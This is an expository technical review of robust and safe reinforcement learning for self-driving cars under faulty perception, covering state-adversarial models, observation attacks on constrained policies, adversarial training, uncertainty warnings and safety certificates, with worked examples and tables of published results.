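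### A vehicle that perception misses

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs $15^2/(2\times 6) = 18.75$ metres to stop. Its perception system fails to detect the vehicle for two seconds, and the car continues at the same speed.

| Time | True gap | Gap left after full braking from here |
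|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 40 m | 21.25 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 6.25 m |
| 1.4 s | 19 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | none, the car collides |
| 2 s | 10 m | none, the car collides |

If the car cannot steer around the other vehicle, the state becomes irrecoverable after just over 1.4 seconds. When the perception system detects the vehicle at two seconds, the car brakes fully but still hits it at about 10 metres per second.

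Throughout those two seconds, every penalty can stay near zero. Empty, straight roads are common in driving data, so the dynamics networks make similar predictions and $u$ is small. The collision predictors in an ensemble all estimate a low risk. No rollout contains a collision, so the large penalty for unsafe trajectories never applies. In a constrained problem, the penalised cost $c + \kappa u$ uses almost none of the safety budget.

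Raising the penalty weights does not help when the observations wrongly show an empty road. The networks receive the same input as they would if the road were empty, so they produce the same output. A weight large enough to slow the car in this case would also slow it on every empty road.

Memory can help only if perception detected the vehicle earlier. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that networks which process a sequence of observations limit the effect of a fault in any single one. But at ten decisions a second, a two-second miss spans 20 observations.

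### Can disagreement reveal a bad observation?

Defenders of ensembles can reply that faulty images often look unusual and unusual inputs make the networks disagree. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) relies on this effect in a related setting. It trains an ensemble of policies to imitate an expert and uses their disagreement to recognise states that the demonstrations did not cover.

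The reply is reasonable when the fault leaves a trace in the input, such as a smear of mud, and such traces were rare in the training data. When Lütjens and colleagues hid a pedestrian's position, the extra disagreement helped their vehicle avoid collisions, but it did not help when one observation in five was missing.

Mud on the lens can raise the uncertainty $u$ for every action by a similar amount. With a penalised reward, only differences in $u$ between actions affect the choice, so the car may carry on as before. A high $u$ is more useful if it triggers a handover to another planner or, as in the method of Kahn and colleagues, increases the penalty on speed.

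Disagreement among the networks is likely to fail as a warning when the faulty input looks normal. Many driving systems pass the planner a list of detected objects instead of an image, and a list that is missing one vehicle still looks normal. Training on faulty images can also remove the warning. If engineers add thousands of muddy images to the data, the networks may learn to agree about them, even though the images don't show what is behind the mud.

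Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* that dangerous perception errors can look ordinary. They tested two conventional planners, neither trained by reinforcement learning, in five CARLA scenarios. Before the tests, they tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario.

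The search first hides one vehicle at a time to find out which omissions cause a crash, then looks for the shortest omission that still causes one. Next, it restores some detections at random and adds small errors in position and orientation. It keeps a change only if the perception score improves and the planner still crashes.

A single missed detection out of 390, combined with an average position error of 6 centimetres, was enough to disrupt a left turn across traffic. Disrupting an attempt to overtake a stationary vehicle took two missed detections out of 341 and an average error of 21 centimetres. Following another car was harder to disrupt, and the best result needed 63 missed detections out of 473. Most of the error sequences scored better on perception quality than 99% of the detector's normal results on a set of real driving scenes.

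Sadeghi and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but there is little reason to expect its members to disagree over errors this ordinary. It is unknown how often such errors occur on the road. Small random changes to the sequences usually prevented the crash, which suggests that each failure needs a rather exact combination of errors. The researchers could not estimate the total probability of all such combinations.

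### Noise, missed objects and deliberate perturbation

Sensor noise shifts each measurement by a random amount. If readings of the 40-metre gap are off by up to half a metre in either direction, averaging several readings cancels most of the error, and braking half a metre early allows for the rest.

Missing an object causes a much larger error. The measured distance to the nearest obstacle might jump from 40 metres to the sensor's maximum range, say 100 metres. Averaging does not help if every reading during the two seconds is wrong in the same way.

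A deliberate perturbation is an error that a person or a search program chooses in order to cause harm. It may be no larger than noise, but it pushes in the worst direction at every step. Researchers also use worst-case errors when nobody is attacking the car, because they rarely know the real probabilities of sensor errors. A policy that stays safe under the worst error of a given size stays safe under all errors up to that size.

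### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give a formal model of worst-case errors, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set $B(s)$ of observations that the vehicle might receive in state $s$. An adversary, $\nu$, picks one of them. At each step:

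1. The true state is $s$, and the policy receives $\nu(s)$ from the set $B(s)$.
2. The policy chooses an action with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$.
3. The scene moves on from the true state $s$, and the reward also depends on $s$.

Their example is a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off. The car plans a route that would be safe from its estimated position but leads into a wall from its true one.

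The value of a policy under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\tilde s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The SA-MDP takes a minimum over observations and treats the dynamics as exact, whereas Thomas and colleagues take a minimum over the next states that an uncertain dynamics model allows. In a partially observable process, observation errors have fixed probabilities that do not depend on the policy, but the adversary in an SA-MDP can exploit the policy's particular weaknesses.

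Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left lane or the right, and $B(s)$ lets the adversary make each case look like the other. A policy that steers away from the apparent obstacle always crashes, because the adversary swaps the two cases. A policy that picks either lane with equal probability crashes half the time. One that always goes left crashes whenever the obstacle is on the left and never when it is on the right. No policy is best in both states, and choosing at random has a better worst case than any deterministic policy. Zhang and colleagues prove both points with a three-state example, so an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy.

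*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) objects that in practice the true and perturbed states usually share the same best action, so the ordinary optimal policy would already be robust. That is plausible for a half-metre error in a 40-metre gap, but it fails for a missed vehicle, because the best action is to brake if the vehicle is there and to drive on if it isn't.

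Although the best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues can limit how much return a given policy loses:

$$V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\,D .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor multiplying $D$ is about 19,800. Returns cannot differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

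Zhang and colleagues still use the bound to motivate a training method, which penalises the policy for changing its action when the observation changes within $B(s)$. On a simulated humanoid robot, this raised the average reward from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, and even without an attack, from 5,271 to 6,624. A robot trained on attacked observations instead could barely perform the task, with an average reward of 234 or less.

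In these robot experiments, $B(s)$ is a small box in which each normalised measurement may change by at most $\epsilon$. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), most related research uses the same kind of box, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does. When the car fails to detect a vehicle, the resulting observation lies far outside this box. Enlarging the box to include such observations would make the smoothness penalty harmful, because it would train the car to act the same whether or not a vehicle is in view.

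An engineer could instead define $B(s)$ by how long an object can stay undetected. For a miss that begins 40 metres away and lasts up to two seconds, the car can still stop if its speed $v$ satisfies

$$2v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 40, \qquad v \le 13\ \text{metres per second, approximately}.$$

Driving at just under 13 metres per second instead of 15 would therefore prevent the collision in the example, even if the vehicle were detected no sooner. If a miss can last indefinitely, the only safe speed is zero. The formal analysis assumes that the adversary depends only on the current state, so the state would have to include how long each object has gone undetected.

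### Why policies at a cost limit are fragile

Zhang and colleagues measure the harm from bad observations as lost reward. But a car can drive dangerously without losing reward, and the reward it loses by arriving late is harmless. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies observation errors in constrained Markov decision processes with a cost limit $d$.

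"On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations" defines a problem as "tempting" if some policy earns more reward than the best policy within the safety limit. Any such policy must break the limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best policy within it. Most driving problems are tempting, since a car can usually save time by taking more risk.

In a tempting problem, the best policy also uses up the whole cost limit. Suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ had an expected cost $J_c(\pi^*)$ below $d$, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy. Before each drive, the software could choose $\pi'$ with probability

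$$\alpha = \frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi^*)}$$

and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The mixture would have an expected cost of exactly $d$ and earn more reward than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ could not have been the best.

At the pedestrian crossing with a limit of 0.001, the optimal car accelerates on a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of approaches, which puts its expected cost exactly at the limit. If observation errors make it accelerate on 11% of approaches, its expected cost rises to 0.0011 and exceeds the limit.

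By the same argument, an error that raises reward can make a car less safe. If altered observations lead an optimal policy to earn more reward than before, its behaviour matches that of a tempting policy, so its cost must exceed the limit. For example, a speedometer that reads slightly low makes a car drive faster and arrive sooner, which would look like an improvement to someone who monitors only journey times.

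### Attacks on trained policies

Liu and colleagues turned this into two attacks. The maximum-reward attack gives the policy the observation

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_r$ is the learned estimate of future reward. The policy chooses its action from the altered observation, but $Q_r$ evaluates that action in the true state. The maximum-cost attack replaces $Q_r$ with $Q_c$, the estimate of future cost. Both attacks follow the gradient of the estimate through the policy network, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

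The attacks were tested on simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") with no traffic. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold or crosses a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The cost limit is 5 per episode. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

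The table shows average costs for policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. "Action change" is an attack from Zhang and colleagues that alters the policy's action as much as possible. The last column shows how the reward changed under the maximum-reward attack.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action change | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Reward |
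|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

All six policies met the limit without an attack, and both new attacks pushed all six far over it. On Car-Run, the cost of a 200-step episode rose from almost nothing to 184, while the reward rose by 11%. The robot had probably learned to drive just below the speed threshold, so a small error in its observations could push it over the threshold at nearly every step.

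The results fit the theory only partly. On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the attack designed to raise reward lowered it, by a third and by more than four fifths respectively, and the cost still rose. The argument about tempting policies cannot explain those two cases. The trained policies also had room below the cost limit, especially in the Run tasks, so an average cost below the limit doesn't mean a policy has a safe margin in each state.

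Random noise of the same size as the deliberate attacks was enough to break the limit on four of the six tasks. This may matter more for driving than the attacks do, since every sensor is noisy and few cars will face an attacker who can choose each reading.

By contrast, when Liu and colleagues tried an attack that minimised reward on four tasks, the robots lost reward but kept the cost at 1.2 or less, which was within the limit. So a policy could pass a robustness test that measures only lost reward and still become dangerous under a different error of the same size.

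Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much one altered observation can raise the expected cost:

$$2L\epsilon\,c_{\max}\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

$L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They infer from $p_s$ that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula barely supports it, because with their discount factor of 0.995 the second term in the brackets is 199, while $p_s$ is at most 1.

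### Training under attack

Their remedy is adversarial training, which *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) counts among the most widely studied defences against altered observations. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy controls the robot while one of the two attacks alters its observations.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy to earn more reward while keeping the cost under attack within the limit.
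3. The software updates $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, and the attack uses the new estimates.
4. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ increases slightly, until it reaches its full value.

The gradual increase keeps a strong attack from preventing exploration at the start.

Each cost in the next table is the higher of the results under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. The smoothness penalty is Zhang and colleagues' method, added to PPO-Lagrangian. The last column shows the reward, without an attack, of the policy trained under the maximum-reward attack, as a share of the ordinary policy's reward.

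| Task | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Trained under maximum cost | Trained under maximum reward | Reward kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89% |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 52.4 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 122.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 85% |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 126.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 66% |

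Adversarial training cut the cost on every task, usually by more than 80%. But the policies trained under the maximum-cost attack still exceeded the limit of 5 on five tasks, and those trained under the maximum-reward attack exceeded it on three. The training also lowered the second group's reward by between 11% and 49%. Some loss of reward is unavoidable, because a robot that must stay under a speed threshold despite a faulty reading has to drive more slowly.

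The smoothness penalty did badly here, although it had worked well for Zhang and colleagues, who judged it by reward. It preserves reward under attack on most of the six tasks, but on four its cost was higher than with ordinary training.

In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the maximum-cost attack meets it under every perturbation in $B(s)$, but the experiments could only approximate that attack, using a learned $Q_c$ and a gradient search. In the table, the policies trained under this approximate attack met the limit on all six tasks when tested against it but exceeded the limit on five under the maximum-reward attack, so the approximation had missed the worst perturbations.

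Training with random noise alone brought the cost under random noise within the limit on five of the six tasks. On Car-Run, it gave almost no protection against the two chosen attacks, and the cost stayed at 184. A team concerned only with ordinary sensor noise might accept that result, provided the noise in training resembles the noise on the road.

FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, has the same vulnerability as PPO-Lagrangian. The attacks raised its cost on Car-Circle from 0 to as much as 48.9, and adversarial training reduced it to 1.6 or less. Liu and colleagues warn that this training requires a lot of computation, because the attack has to run while the robot gathers data, and that it may be unstable in complex problems with many inputs. Camera-based driving is one such problem. *TCRL* (2026) adds that some earlier defences overlook an attack's effect on later states, even though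 an action that is safe now can lead to a state where the next false reading does more harm.

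## Driving policies built for uncertain perception

To handle inaccurate observations, engineers can give the policy a signal when perception is unreliable, reward it for keeping the car where perception works well, or train it on deliberately disturbed observations. Researchers have tried all three in driving simulators, but their tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly.

### Warning the policy

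Grabowsky and colleagues tested an idealized warning. In the CARLA simulator, a car has to drive 150 metres along a straight road as quickly as possible. Two cars ahead brake periodically, and a third follows it. The policy controls the throttle and brake but not the steering. Its overhead image of the road is only 4 by 25 pixels, with a different shade for each type of object.

The experimenters delete cars from this image, but not from the road, in four ways:

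- the nearest car ahead
- both cars ahead
- the car behind
- all three cars

The warning is a "one-hot" code of four digits, at most one of which is 1. For example, 1000 means the nearest car ahead is missing from the image, and 0000 means the image is correct.

The car earns 3 to 5 points for each metre of progress, with more per metre early in the run. It gains 100 points for finishing and loses 50 if it collides, takes longer than 7,500 time steps, or covers less than 3 metres in the first 500. A collision therefore carries the same penalty as running out of time. That penalty equals the reward for 10 to 17 metres of progress, although a car that fails also misses the rewards for the rest of the route.

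Grabowsky and colleagues trained one policy on correct images, one on images with deletions but no warning, and one on images with deletions and the warning. In training with deletions, the simulator chose at random among the correct image and the four deletions, kept that choice for 50 to 400 steps, and then chose again. The "mixed" test works the same way, while the other tests keep one condition for the whole run. The table shows the percentage of 60 runs that each policy finished. Most of these percentages are calculated from the differences between policies that the paper reports.

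| Test | Trained on correct images | Deletions, no warning | Deletions, with warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct image | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest car ahead missing | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead missing | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All cars missing | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixed | 0% | 58% | 33% |

Whenever the car ahead was missing from the image throughout a run, the policy trained on correct images drove into it after about 44 metres. Training with deletions made the policy drive more defensively, and it finished more than half of its runs in the mixed test. Adding the warning lowered the finishing rate in every test.

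Grabowsky and colleagues still conclude that the warned car adapts to the situation and generally finishes faster while accounting for risks. Its driving style in the mixed test partly fits that description.

| Average in the mixed test | No warning | With warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance travelled | 132.8 m | 115.9 m |
| Time steps per run | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Share of steps spent braking | 70% | 57% |
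| Gap to the car ahead | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |

The warned car's average speed was about a third higher than the unwarned car's. But the times include failed runs, and a crash ends a run early. Given the mean and spread of the warned car's times, at most six of its 40 failures can have been time-outs, and given its distances, at most three can have been runs that barely started. It must therefore have collided in more than half of its 60 runs, which made it more dangerous in this test than the unwarned car, which failed only 25 times for any reason.

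The difference may be due to chance in training, since the results cover only one policy per condition. Or the warned car may have followed more closely while the image was correct, leaving it too little room when the car ahead disappeared. In a run that Grabowsky and colleagues describe, the gap shrank to between 10 and 15 metres while the code indicated that only the car behind was missing. When the code indicated that the car ahead was missing, the gap widened slowly.

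The warning also does not include the missing car's position. The policy receives only the latest image, so it cannot use the car's last visible position. This helps explain why even a perfect warning was useless when the nearest car ahead stayed hidden for the whole run.

A warning might help more on a real road than in the simulator. The simulator always starts with two cars ahead, so an empty image is suspicious even without a warning code. When all the cars were missing from the image, the unwarned car braked on 95% of steps and covered only 46 metres on average. An empty image of a real road usually means that the road is empty, so braking every time would not be practical.

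### When the warning can be wrong

The code in this experiment is always correct, arrives immediately and identifies the missing cars. No real estimator can do all of this. Uncertainty estimators for camera networks usually score what is in the image, so they can give a low uncertainty score to a clearly visible van that hides a pedestrian. Grabowsky and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated these estimators almost entirely on vision tasks, such as finding false detections, and not by their effect on driving.

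A policy trained with a perfect code has no incentive to keep a safety margin when the code is 0000. If a real estimator then missed one error in ten, the car would be following closely when it needed more distance. Training with the imperfect estimator would lead the policy to keep some margin, but the right margin depends on how common the errors are.

Suppose the estimator gives a warning 90% of the time when a car ahead is missing and 5% of the time when none is. A car ahead is missing 60% of the time in the mixed training, but suppose this happens 1% of the time on the road.

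| Probability that a car ahead is missing | In training | On the road |
|---|---:|---:|
| After a warning | 96% | 15% |
| Without a warning | 14% | 0.1% |

A policy trained with errors more frequent than they are on the road would brake hard for warnings that are mostly false, and would be needlessly cautious the rest of the time. The engineer could train with errors at their real frequency, but then the policy would see few of them. Alternatively, the engineer could convert each warning into the probability of an error under road conditions, much as a collision predictor trained on too many collisions needs its odds corrected. Grabowsky and colleagues did not test wrong or delayed codes, so their effect on driving is unknown.

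### Rewarding a clear view

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the perfect code with estimated uncertainty. Their software represents the scene as a graph that links the car to every nearby vehicle, pedestrian, traffic light and lane marking. Each link holds the object's relative position, velocity and type, along with a variance that rises when the observation is noisy or ambiguous. Uddin and colleagues call this variance aleatoric. Because it describes the quality of the observation, it largely measures perceptual uncertainty.

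The policy gives more weight to objects that are close and clearly observed, so it reacts less to flickering false detections. This weighting could endanger a pedestrian half hidden by fog, because the car should be more careful when a pedestrian's position is uncertain. However, the policy also receives the uncertainty as a separate input, so it can still learn to slow down then.

During training, an ensemble of value networks adds an estimate of model uncertainty. The software combines this with the observation variance into one number, $\bar\sigma$, which affects the reward:

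$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{progress}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{comfort}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{confidence}} .$$

The safety term falls when the car leaves the lane centre, gets too close to others or breaks a traffic rule. The comfort term falls with abrupt acceleration and steering. The confidence term rises as $\bar\sigma$ falls, so the car receives more reward in states it observes well.

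Like a penalty on model uncertainty, the confidence term can change a decision only if the available actions differ in uncertainty. A car passing a parked van can see more of the pavement if it moves out by a metre. If the confidence and progress terms both run from 0 to 1, and moving out raises the confidence term from 0.2 to 0.6, this adds 0.06 to the reward, enough to offset a loss of up to 0.2 in the progress term. But in thick, even fog, every action leaves the view about equally bad, so the confidence term has little effect.

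Uddin and colleagues also use $\bar\sigma$ to control exploration. They train with soft actor-critic and reduce its bonus for varied actions as $\bar\sigma$ rises, so the car tries fewer random actions in fog or where the value networks disagree. Less random driving is not necessarily slower, although they describe the result as cautious. If the policy favours accelerating in fog, a smaller bonus makes it accelerate more consistently. The value networks run only during training. On the road, the car would run only the policy network, which made 20 decisions a second on a desktop graphics card.

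The policy trained in a CARLA town at night, in heavy rain and dense fog. The table shows how performance changed when Uddin and colleagues removed parts of the system. Lower values are better in the first two columns. The driving score was measured in a second town.

| Version | Collisions per km | Deviation from lane centre | Driving score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.006 | 0.65 | 214.3 |
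| No uncertainty in the weighting of objects | 0.008 | 0.76 | 203.5 |
| No ensemble of value networks | 0.009 | 0.68 | 208.1 |
| No control of exploration | 0.008 | 0.71 | 206.7 |
| Reward only for events such as collisions | 0.009 | 0.74 | 195.9 |

Every removal made the results slightly worse, which suggests that each part helps, but the difference in collisions could easily be chance. Over 1,000 kilometres, the full system would have about six collisions and the others eight or nine. The last row replaces the whole continuous reward, so the table does not show what the confidence term contributes.

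The system is also meant to generalise to new places. Training aligns the policy's actions, its weighting of objects and its uncertainty across towns, and success in the second town reached 85%. Success reached 100% in a third town with no further training, compared with 91.2% in the town where the policy trained, so the third town was probably easier. The system also earned 45% more reward than RaSc, a risk-aware imitation method, but that comparison favours a policy trained to maximise this reward.

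All of these uses depend on $\bar\sigma$ rising when perception is wrong. Uddin and colleagues call $\bar\sigma$ a "calibrated confidence signal" in one version of their abstract, but the one in the conference proceedings does not use the word "calibrated". None of their reported results compares $\bar\sigma$ with actual errors in the observed scene.

### Training against disturbed observations

A car can also train against an adversary that disturbs its observations, and then drive without estimating uncertainty. Liu and colleagues did this with simulated robots and no traffic. A group at Beijing Jiaotong University later applied the idea to a left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO, in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

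In both, the policy receives the car's speed and heading and the relative position and motion of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only the acceleration. The adversary can change each input by at most $\epsilon$. If distances are scaled so that 1 stands for 200 metres, the sensing range in the 2026 study, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ lets the adversary change a distance by up to 10 metres.

The adversary is a network trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only when the car collides. At each step it outputs a target acceleration, and a 50-iteration search then looks for the disturbance within the limit that brings the policy's output closest to that target. Because the adversary trains on whole episodes, it can learn to set up a collision several steps ahead. An adversary that minimised the car's reward might only slow the car down, as Liu and colleagues found with their robots.

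In their method, IGCARL, Fan and colleagues let the adversary disturb every step. They train the car under two constraints. The first limits the estimated collision risk of the action the car would choose from the clean observation. The second limits how far that action may change when the observation is disturbed, much like the smoothness penalty for the state-adversarial decision process. The table gives success rates over 200 runs. SAC is ordinary soft actor-critic, and DARRL is an earlier driving method trained against disturbances.

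| Limit $\epsilon$ | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

IGCARL's training reduced its performance only slightly on clean observations. It completed every turn at an average of 12.6 metres per second, compared with 13.1 for SAC. Fan and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is the relative gain over DARRL at $\epsilon = 0.05$, equivalent to 19 percentage points. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, IGCARL did slightly worse than both other methods in the table.

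Its success rate was also higher at 0.05 than at 0.03. Every disturbance allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so for a given policy the worst attack cannot become weaker as the limit rises. Either the adversary failed to find the worst attack at 0.05, or different policies were tested at the two limits. If the adversary failed, a better one could raise IGCARL's collision rate at 0.05 above the reported 12.8%.

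### Attacking only at critical moments

Wei and colleagues argue that perception errors cause accidents at only a few critical moments, and that constant attacks leave the car with too few clean observations to learn from. In support of the first point, Sadeghi and colleagues found in tests of conventional planners that a single missed detection could disrupt a left turn. In Wei and colleagues' method, CARRL, the adversary may disturb at most five steps in a run of up to 30, and it learns when to do so. CARRL stores the attacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them, so the policy trains on them often even though they are rare. The limit on changes in the policy's action applies only to these steps.

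The next table gives collision rates, averaged over several training runs with 500 test episodes each. SAC-Lag is soft actor-critic with a safety constraint.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

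CARRL had by far the fewest collisions under attack, and it completed every turn when there was none. However, its collision rate rose almost ninefold between limits of 0.05 and 0.07. A team would therefore need to know the size of its perception errors quite precisely before relying on such a policy. (At 0.07, the success and collision rates of CARRL and SAC-Lag are exact mirror images, including their spread across training runs. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

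Part of CARRL's advantage probably comes from driving more slowly. On clean observations it averaged 11.0 metres per second, compared with 13.0 for PPO. At the maximum braking of 7.6 metres per second squared, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 11.1 to 7.9 metres. Wei and colleagues did not separate the effect of speed from the effect of training by testing the other methods at the lower speed.

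The reward in both studies barely penalizes slow driving. At each step, the car earns its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it collides. A slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to complete the turn, so its total reward before discounting is about the same. A car that collides loses only the equivalent of one step's reward at top speed, plus the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route.

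Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL with the adversary attacking at every step. The standard version had a 26.83% lower collision rate than this one and a 6.5% lower success rate. Since both rates were lower, more of its runs must have ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn, presumably because the car ran out of time.

The 2026 study doesn't include IGCARL, and the two sets of results can't simply be combined. DARRL's success rate without any attack was 98.5% in one study and 81.7% in the other, although the task was nominally the same.

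### Proving that no small disturbance causes a crash

A policy that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) try to certify safety against all disturbances up to a given size. Their certificate guarantees that the car will not enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning guaranteed only that the policy's action would not change, or that its reward would stay above some level.

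They split the policy in two. A perception network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a decision network estimates the value of each action at those positions. For a given limit $\epsilon$, the software then works as follows:

1. It calculates bounds on the positions that the perception network could output for any image within the limit.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each action could have for those positions.
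3. It keeps every action that could come out on top.
4. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the process from the resulting states.

Suppose the value of braking lies between 4 and 6, that of holding speed between 5 and 7, and that of accelerating between 1 and 3. No disturbance within the limit can make the car accelerate, because accelerating is worth at most 3 and holding speed at least 5, so the software follows only two branches, braking and holding speed. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the certificate holds, and the software tries a larger $\epsilon$. Loose bounds can add actions that no disturbance could cause, which makes the certified limit too low but never too high.

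The tree of possible futures grows quickly. With five actions, it has about 12 million nodes after ten steps and 38 billion after 15. In tests on three simulated highway scenarios, the software explored less than 5% of the tree for five steps, less than 0.01% for ten and less than 0.001% for 15. A cap of 500 nodes would by itself keep the shares tiny for longer horizons, but few searches reached it. Each node still requires a simulation and bounds on both networks, and the search repeats for each new $\epsilon$. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik report the share of the tree explored, not the running time. The search can stop at any time and return the largest limit certified so far.

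Policies without adversarial training, or with a standard version of it, received no meaningful certificate. A hybrid method best balanced reward and certified safety. It trains the whole policy against disturbances and gives the perception network extra training to estimate positions correctly under them. The training disturbances changed each pixel's brightness by at most one to three levels out of 255.

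The proof also requires a known starting state and a simulator that predicts the next state exactly. When perception is faulty, the car's starting state is uncertain, and other drivers don't behave exactly as a simulator predicts. The certificate is therefore better suited to checking a policy on test scenarios before release than on the road. At ten decisions a second, 15 steps cover only 1.5 seconds, so the car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second could pass the check when it is already in an irrecoverable state.

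### What each method needs to know about the error

| Method | Needed in training or testing | Needed while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Warning code | which objects are missing, and how often the warning is wrong | a current warning |
| Uncertainty in the state and reward | a score that rises with the error | a score for each detected object |
| Training against disturbances | a limit on the size of the error, and perhaps on how often it occurs | nothing |
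| Certificate | a limit, an exact simulator and a known starting state | nothing, if computed in advance |

A policy given only a limit on perception error must allow for an error at every moment, which may be why CARRL drives slowly even when its observations are clean. A reliable warning of errors could let the car slow down only when necessary. But limits are easier to obtain, because an engineer can measure past perception errors without recognising each one as it happens.

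None of these methods, as tested, would reliably handle the stationary vehicle that perception misses for two seconds. A warning would help only if the estimator detected the omission. In Uddin and colleagues' graph, an undetected vehicle has no link and therefore no variance, so $\bar\sigma$ can stay low. The disturbances in the left-turn studies and those covered by the certificate are too small to remove a vehicle from the observations.

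Training could cover this case if the adversary deleted vehicles as Grabowsky and colleagues did, but at the most dangerous moments. Wei and colleagues' budget of attacked steps would then limit how long a vehicle can stay hidden. To cover the two-second miss at ten decisions a second, the budget would have to allow 20 consecutive steps, and the policy would need memory.
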